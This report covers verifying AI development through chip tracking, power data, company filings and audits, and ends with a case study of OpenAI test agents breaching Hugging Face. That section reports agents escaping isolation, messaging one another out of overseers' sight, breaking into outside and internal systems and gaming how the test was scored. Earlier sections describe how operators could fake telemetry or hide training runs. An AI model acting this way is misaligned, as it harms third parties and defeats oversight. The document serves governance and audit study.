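Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry that would track every advanced chip from one holder to the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, also prioritises tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, whereas few companies can make the chips.

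A chip registry would need a minimum size, since inspectors can't visit everyone with a few GPUs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach that limit, so the largest group allowed outside monitored sites is too slow to be of much use for a banned run.

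For larger sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests "compute accounting". The operator logs what its chips do, a verifier checks the log, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The log has to be nearly complete, because a 10,000-chip cluster that can reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in twelve days needs only 3% of a year to do so. A log that covered 95% of the chips' time would leave room for such a run, and ruling out a run of 10^24 FLOP would require a log more than 99.6% complete.

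A basic log can't meet this standard by itself, because the operator chooses the labels. A detailed training record is much harder to fake. The verifier can repeat parts of the declared training and see whether the results match, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets, and none exists yet.

Model registries need less technology. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register their most capable models before public release and review the entries twice a year. Developers who didn't comply would pay a percentage of their turnover, and businesses would have to check that the models they use are registered. That check gives developers a commercial reason to comply, but only for models they want to sell. The three unreleased models that METR learned about at Anthropic would not have had to be registered.

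### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips, but they can't rely on serial numbers alone. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives describes smugglers who had already sent servers to China when they learned of an upcoming inspection. They copied the serial numbers and attached them to other servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests installing security cameras after the first count, so that inspectors would notice if declared chips left the building.

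A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs the reply with a secret digital key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from less than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass this test with a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, because the round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but making it seem closer would require extracting the key and answering from a nearby computer. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

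Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced a Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, and exporters to report signs of diversion. In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that data-centre operators can choose to install. It can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Because installation is voluntary, smugglers would leave it out, and the software mainly helps honest owners keep track of their chips. If the law required every chip to respond, however, a missing response could prompt an inspection.

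### What the counters on a chip add

Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. To find out, a monitor could use GPU telemetry, the readings a chip already produces of its power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Training and inference leave different patterns in these readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy from readings taken once a second, without access to the model or its data.

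That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clusters are training a model, and that the classifier is wrong 1.8% of the time for either kind of cluster. It would probably find all ten, but it would also flag about 18 of the other 990. A monitor could use the result to decide where to look first, but not as proof of a violation.

The 98.2% figure also depends on the operator being honest. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could alter them or replay an old recording. Readings from external sensors that pick up a chip's electromagnetic emissions would be harder to fake, though they might also reveal secrets about the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an external link just fast enough to carry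 text. The group could run a model that answers customers' questions, but it could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model with them efficiently.

Even reliable telemetry would show only that training took place. Two developers can use the same chips and the same number of FLOP, and one may produce a weather model while the other produces a model that can break into corporate networks. A monitor would need to test the models or see the training records to tell them apart.

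### When fewer chips can do the same work

A more basic objection is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement halves every year, it will be 32 times smaller after five years. The 16 chips that needed five years to perform 10^24 FLOP could then match that run's result in about eight weeks. Even if a registry counted every large cluster correctly, dangerous training could take place on groups of chips too small to register.

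Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that regulators can keep lowering the compute threshold. An expert panel would adjust it whenever a model reaches a certain score on a broad set of capability evaluations with less compute than the previous best. This is a sensible use of evaluations, but it works only for models that evaluators can test and whose training compute they know, so a secret improvement would not change the threshold. Each reduction would also bring more and smaller sites under monitoring, and the smallest are the hardest to find by satellite.

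The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms. Counting chips can't detect new ideas, so enforcing this restriction would depend partly on evidence from interviews and whistleblowers.

Chip counts are more useful for identifying who can build the most capable models, and so which developers to watch most closely, than for ruling out every dangerous model. Better algorithms let developers with few chips do more, but they also help the companies with the most chips, which can use the compute they save to train something stronger. A developer with a hundred times as much compute as its rivals will probably stay ahead unless those rivals have much better methods.

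## What does electricity data reveal about AI data centres?

Estimates of who owns AI chips start mainly from sales figures and company disclosures. Electricity data can also be used to estimate how many chips a site holds, because every chip needs power and turns nearly all of it into heat. According to Epoch AI, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity in January 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 13 MW. By November 2026 the largest AI data centre was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,037 MW, more than the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego uses on average. Even if a developer keeps the contract for such a site secret, it can't easily hide the power supply and cooling plant.

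### Converting megawatts into chips

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. Sastry and colleagues used a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight of these chips, which is about 1,275 watts per chip, including its share of the server's other processors, memory and fans. Epoch AI adds 14% for the rest of the computing equipment in the building, which brings the total to about 1,450 watts per chip. IT power is the power that all the computing equipment draws.

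The building also needs electricity for cooling and lighting, and loses some in its power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead:

PUE = total power of the facility ÷ IT power

Most published figures are averages over a year. Google's was 1.09 in 2025, and the average for data centres of at least 30 MW is 1.44. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE instead, because a site needs enough capacity for the hottest days. Its default is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators. Dividing a site's power by everything that one chip requires gives the number of chips:

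number of chips = site power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14 × PUE)

The table applies this to a site with a total capacity of 100 MW. The lower figure in each range assumes a PUE of 1.4 and the higher one a PUE of 1.2.

| Chips installed | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 49,000 to 57,000 | 49,000 to 57,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.18 kW | 33,000 to 38,000 | 82,000 to 96,000 |
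| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | – | – | 34,000 to 40,000 |

The Huawei figures are scaled down from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which estimates that the site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who knows only the power of a 100 MW site should therefore allow for anything from 34,000 to 96,000 H100-equivalents. Learning which chips the site uses would narrow this range much more than learning its PUE.

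The conversion from power to computing capacity also changes over time. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. At those rates, computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites grows by about 40% a year.

Analysts also need to know whether a power figure is a maximum or an average. If a 100 MW site draws 70 MW on average and an analyst mistakes that average for the site's capacity, their estimate of the number of chips will be 30% too low.

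### Requests, permits, images and meters

The earliest sign of a data centre is often its request for a grid connection. The developer tells the utility how much power it wants, sometimes years before the site can use it. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* describes how a project's power can move from requested to qualified, studied, contracted, allocated and finally energized, meaning the site is connected and can draw power. The utility AEP has 41 gigawatts (GW) under contract, but even customers with contracts may not get their power on the dates they expect.

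Utility filings can show how much power a particular site receives. Cleanview cites a May 2025 document from the Memphis utility showing that SpaceXAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid for its Colossus 1 data centre and had asked for another 150 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, so even the full 300 MW from the grid could not run it at capacity. An estimate of the number of chips based on the utility document alone would have been too low.

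Developers obtain permits before or during construction. Data centres normally need an air permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but many of the largest AI sites now install much less backup. Some applications also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. However, developers change their plans, and not all local governments publish permits online.

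Satellite images show what the developer has built. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and detailed enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better show individual cooling fans. To tell an AI data centre from a warehouse, Epoch AI's staff look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. They sometimes use drone video and thermal images to find out when a site has started operating.

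Some sites are hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious outside fans, but can house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips.

Once a site is running, its meter gives the most direct measurement of its electricity use. But utilities usually keep an individual customer's readings confidential, and the statistics they publish combine many customers.

### How Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2

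SpaceXAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, was the largest operating site in Epoch AI's database in September 2026, with an estimated 946 MW of IT power. Epoch's usual method starts by identifying the cooling equipment in satellite images and counting the units. Its staff then estimate what each unit can do from the number and diameter of its fans and the space it takes up, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The next step is a simple calculation:

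IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the coolers also remove heat from power supplies and lights. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow in a permit document implied about 212 MW, which is an unusually good match.

For Colossus 2, Epoch AI also had a more precise source: the S-1 filing that SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had to make before selling shares to the public. The filing lists chip numbers and power for each stage of the project, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) matches those stages to the images.

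| Date | Evidence from images | Addition according to the S-1 | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | – | – |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | About 110,000 GB200 chips, 210 MW | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First large array of condensers in operation | 110,000 GB300 chips, 220 MW | 490 MW |
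| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW and generation for about 900 MW | At least 220,000 GB300 chips, over 400 MW | 946 MW |

Epoch AI believes the S-1 counts only server power. The three stages add up to about 830 MW, and adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 946 MW. The size of the estimate therefore comes mainly from the company's figures, while the images show when each stage was ready and whether the site could support it. Estimates based on the cooling and the turbines were each slightly lower. Epoch uses permits at many other sites but does not list them among its main evidence for this one.

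The images were more useful in January 2026, when Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that a satellite image published by Epoch AI's researchers showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch's timeline puts the site's IT power at 239 MW that month.

About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. For Colossus 2, that would mean a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW. The uncertainty there is probably smaller, because the company disclosed its chip numbers and both physical checks came within about 10% of the estimate.

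Power use is harder to estimate at sites with less evidence. Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure where one was available, but Epoch had adjusted the model using the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause larger errors than miscounting it. When Epoch's staff mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

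### The Texas queue

Connection requests are a much less reliable guide to what companies will build. The queue of large users seeking power from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages the state's main grid, stood at 226 GW in late 2025, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the queue had passed 474 GW by August 2026, with roughly 90% of it for data centres. The highest demand the grid had ever met was 91 GW, on 22 July.

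The total in the queue is implausibly large. By the conversion formula, if developers built all the data centres in the queue and filled them with GB200s, at a PUE of 1.4, the sites would hold about 350 million H100-equivalents, 17 times as many as the world bought from 2022 to 2025.

Much of the excess comes from companies that apply at several sites before choosing one. A company that wants 500 MW but applies for it in four places adds 2 GW to the queue. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, has said "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

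Texas has tried to discourage speculative requests through Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that applicants must prove they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, but a developer could still be looking for sites in other states.

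In 2026 ERCOT also began to assess requests of 75 MW or more in groups, the first called Batch Zero. Mondaq's *ERCOT’s Proposed “Batch Zero” Process* explains the three classes. Base load covers projects that already have power or are mature enough to need no further study, studied load covers fairly mature projects that still need a study, and excluded projects have to wait for a later batch. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results of ERCOT's provisional sorting in September.

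| Class | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The classes add up to 496.5 GW, not 474 GW, and contain far fewer than the 1,800 projects in the queue, so ERCOT evidently didn't take the two totals from the same list. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the included projects, 191.8 GW, and quotes an ERCOT official's warning that the numbers would change. Still, excluded projects accounted for about 60% of the power ERCOT sorted. Some of them may be serious projects at an early stage, so their 302 GW is not an estimate of fictitious demand.

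Texas has not yet established how many of the included projects are real either. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit, and ERCOT stopped approving connections for large data centres while it carried out the audit. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* describes the audit's two parts. In the first, ERCOT checks the statements applicants made to qualify for Batch Zero, and removes a project if a statement was materially false or the applicant doesn't answer. In the second, it surveys data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more that are not yet connected about their electricity and water use, on-site generation, subsidies and owners.

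KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the surveyed projects had responded by 3 December. ERCOT had not yet published any results, but it planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present the findings a week later. It had asked more than 400 projects to make their answers public, and only six had agreed. ERCOT thought companies might be worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates. Unless many more projects agree to publish, outsiders will see mostly totals, even though the state will have detailed data on nearly every large project.

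### Who has to report

The European Union collects data from much smaller sites. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use and other figures each year. In the first round, in 2024, only about a third of the sites thought to be covered reported. The public sees only totals for countries and the Union, so outside analysts can't use the scheme to check a particular data centre.

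The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects data on utilities' electricity sales by broad type of customer. Data centres mostly count as commercial customers, along with offices and shops. The EIA has been testing surveys of data centres, but these pilots are not a national register.

The Texas commission's staff have proposed a standard contract for large users that would require them to disclose their energy and water use and let ERCOT and the staff verify the figures. If the commission adopts this, Texas will have a continuing source of data after the audit ends.

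Converting the thresholds into chips shows how different these schemes are. The table includes the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues proposed.

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed limit outside monitored sites | About 30 kW | 16 |
| EU reporting | 500 kW of IT power | 340 |
| Texas survey | 25 MW | 12,000 to 14,000 |
| Texas Batch Zero | 75 MW | 37,000 to 43,000 |

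A site with 12,000 H100s could fall just below the threshold for the Texas survey. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, it could still reach the AI Act's training threshold in about 24 days.

### What power data can miss

A company that generates its own electricity may not appear in grid data. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) notes that sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, though the state may still require them to register. Abbott's pause also left out self-powered sites, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

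Colossus 2 shows how on-site power can complicate the search for records. Its gas turbines are across the state border in Mississippi and supply the data centre over private lines, so an analyst who checked only the Memphis utility would miss them. But companies that avoid the grid leave other evidence, because turbines are large and usually need air permits.

Small sites are a more serious gap, because Epoch AI generally includes American sites only if it expects them to reach about 100 MW of IT power. It estimated on 3 December that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Ten sites of 50 MW could hold as many chips as one site of 500 MW, and each would be easier to mistake for an ordinary industrial building. Scher and colleagues include power monitoring among the ways to locate chips, but 16 H100s draw about as much power as a few dozen homes,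 so finding groups that small would require other evidence.

Power data also can't identify who is using the chips. An analyst watching only the electricity supply of Colossus 1 could not have learned that Anthropic rented the whole site in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Many sites run several kinds of work at once, including work for different customers.

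A site's power capacity does not show whether it is used for training or inference, but a detailed meter record might. A large training run makes thousands of chips work and pause together, while inference tends to follow customers' daily habits. However, an operator could smooth out the load with batteries, and Colossus 2 already has a large battery facility.

Baker and colleagues propose putting power meters and other sensors inside data centres, so that a verifier could compare the readings with the work the operator has declared. Researchers would first need to develop a good way to predict how much power a given AI workload should use. They also need tests that can catch an operator who writes wasteful code to make the declared work account for more of the power.

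## What do companies have to report, and what can auditors confirm?

Power readings can show that a data centre is busy, but the people who know what it is doing work for the developer. Company reports make some of this knowledge public. Listed companies have to report their finances, and a growing number of laws require AI developers to report on safety. Financial reports are more reliable, mainly because independent auditors check a company's accounts every year, while few outsiders check its statements about safety.

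### Financial reports

Capital spending is the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as land, buildings and servers. An analyst can convert it into a rough number of chips. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion in a quarter, with 50% to 70% of it going to AI servers. If each H100 costs about $31,000, the company has bought about 160,000 to 226,000 H100s or their equivalent. Company accounts rarely give the share spent on AI servers, so the analyst has to guess it.

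Companies list their large purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy things in the future, in the notes to their accounts. These can reveal plans years before a data centre opens, but the total may mix chips with electricity and building leases. Segment revenue is the sales of one part of a business. A cloud division's revenue includes ordinary web hosting as well as AI, whereas Nvidia's data-centre revenue is a much closer guide to sales of AI chips.

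A company that offers shares to the public has to describe its business in detail, sometimes for the first time. The SpaceX filing, for example, gave chip numbers for Colossus 2. Privately held American developers generally don't have to publish accounts.

In the United States, an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether a listed company's annual accounts fairly present its finances. At larger companies, the auditor also examines the internal controls meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Quarterly accounts get a lighter review. The audit does not cover chip counts or megawatts reported elsewhere in a filing, though the auditor should notice if these clearly contradict the accounts. Investors can sue over false statements in a share-offering document, so its chip numbers still deserve more trust than an announcement like Elon Musk's about Colossus 2.

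### Safety reports

Developers publish several kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out which dangers the developer will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A model card, also called a system card, accompanies a new model and summarises its test results and safeguards. An incident notice describes something that went wrong.

The developer writes all of these, and readers often can't tell how much outsiders contributed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the state of outside assessment at the end of 2025 and found that system cards often omitted details of the methods and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They usually tested a model once, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without letting the evaluators retest them.

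### The duties in force and to come

The table lists the main rules for developers of the most advanced models as of December 2026.

| Rule | Start | Main threshold | Authority in charge | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP of training compute | European Commission's AI Office | External evaluation, under the Code of Practice |
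| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | As in California | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Annual independent audit |
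| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | None; six companies signed | None | External auditor or evaluator |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its training-compute threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice offers a way to comply and adds detail. For example, companies that sign it should send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. They should also arrange independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

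According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the three American state laws all require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, explains that most of these duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue threshold. A start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue would therefore be exempt from most of them.

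California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York will give them 72 hours. California keeps the individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so outside analysts will be able to see how common incidents are but not which developers had them.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and assesses its internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and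 the publication of their reports. The law also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and to send directors quarterly summaries of those concerns.

Illinois law requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass an audit by following it. Passing therefore does not establish that a company's models are safe.

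California has instead regulated the auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, and Senate Bill 813 sets rules for organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law. According to a BillTrack50 summary written before the signing, AB 1405 would bar auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. SB 53 still does not require any developer to hire an auditor.

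The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirement, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so two signatories could both say they had passed an outside check after very different examinations. It also relies on the board to make sure the company fixes any problems.

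### How a technical audit works

A technical audit begins with an agreement on which claims, models and parts of the company the auditor will examine. The auditor then obtains access, gathers evidence, lets the company correct factual errors in a draft and publishes an opinion. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the published report state what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. They think the auditor should count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

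Auditors distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some information about its inner workings, while white-box access includes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Auditors also need access to the company itself, for example to its staff, its records of how it divides its compute, and its minutes of decisions about releases.

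Brundage and colleagues combine these elements into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
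| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, training logs, staff interviews | Careless practices and selective reporting in the areas examined | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
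| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might state that in three weeks of testing, it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it repeated some of the company's tests, got the same results and found that staff had followed the rules for releasing the model.

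Audits at the lower levels are better at finding carelessness than fraud. Suppose a company lists 1,000 training jobs and an auditor examines 60 at random. If staff broke the rules in 50 of the jobs, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If they broke the rules in only one job, the chance is 6%. If the company left that job off the list, the chance is zero, however many listed jobs the auditor examines. To find an unlisted job, the auditor needs a complete account of how the company used its chips, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at AAL-3 and above.

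They recommend AAL-1 for all developers within about a year of the state of the art and AAL-2 for the leading ones. They regard METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily in the methods. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

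The paper's warning about "abstraction errors" does not depend on those estimates. An abstraction error occurs when an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company and readers take the result to cover the whole. For example, the audited model may be the company's safest, or engineers may have given it new tools since the audit. A company can also protect its public product well while leaving its research systems exposed.

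Longer access could reduce such errors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI developer for an extended period. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see changes as they happened and follow up on an unexpected answer the next day. Their value will depend on whether they can examine internal models, choose their own questions and publish unwelcome findings.

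### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other while they worked on a difficult cybersecurity test. The table shows how long the warning signs took to reach the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
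|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, and pauses some evaluations |
| 7–8 July | The evaluations resume, and the agents find a new way to communicate |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
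| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI alert leads to an investigation, which links the company's agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full report; METR and Redwood Research publish a separate one |

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore provided the first public evidence. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face also published the first detailed account, on 29 July. OpenAI offered only seven bullet points at that stage, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

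OpenAI's August report contained information that only the company could have supplied. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the missed warnings in May and June, and OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

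OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the report, explains why the early signs did not stop the tests. The people who responded to the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen it in May. An auditor who interviewed both teams might have made the connection.

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood, is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. The three investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

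Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would therefore have missed the model that most of the attacking agents ran on.

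The outsiders, METR and Redwood, also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, although many press reports had said they were looking for them. The motive METR and Redwood found is more worrying because it involves deceiving the people who run the test. OpenAI's summary still called searching for solutions online a primary driver, but it agrees that most agents already had the answers, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

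Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. The outside investigators partly fill this gap. They report that the instructions clearly told the agents to solve each task in one particular way and warned that other approaches would fail.

### How independent was the investigation?

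METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the questions and the dates. The investigation did not cover what happened during training before 26 June, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their agreement with OpenAI's account is therefore useful evidence about how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but not about whether the company has fixed the problem.

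OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. METR says that, apart from the gaps the report points out, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR stands by the findings, but admits that its wish to keep developers willing to invite outsiders influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

The investigators could not read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes accepted other agents' excuses too readily. The investigators did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out.

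METR's staff first spent two days at OpenAI and then reported which data were missing or unclear. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of records. The extra access improved the result, which is a good reason to let auditors follow up on their own questions even when the company cooperates from the start.

### Did anyone have to report it?

Existing laws only partly cover incidents like this one. The Next Web points out that the AI Act's duty to report incidents applies to models on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, is publicly available, so the duty might apply to its role.

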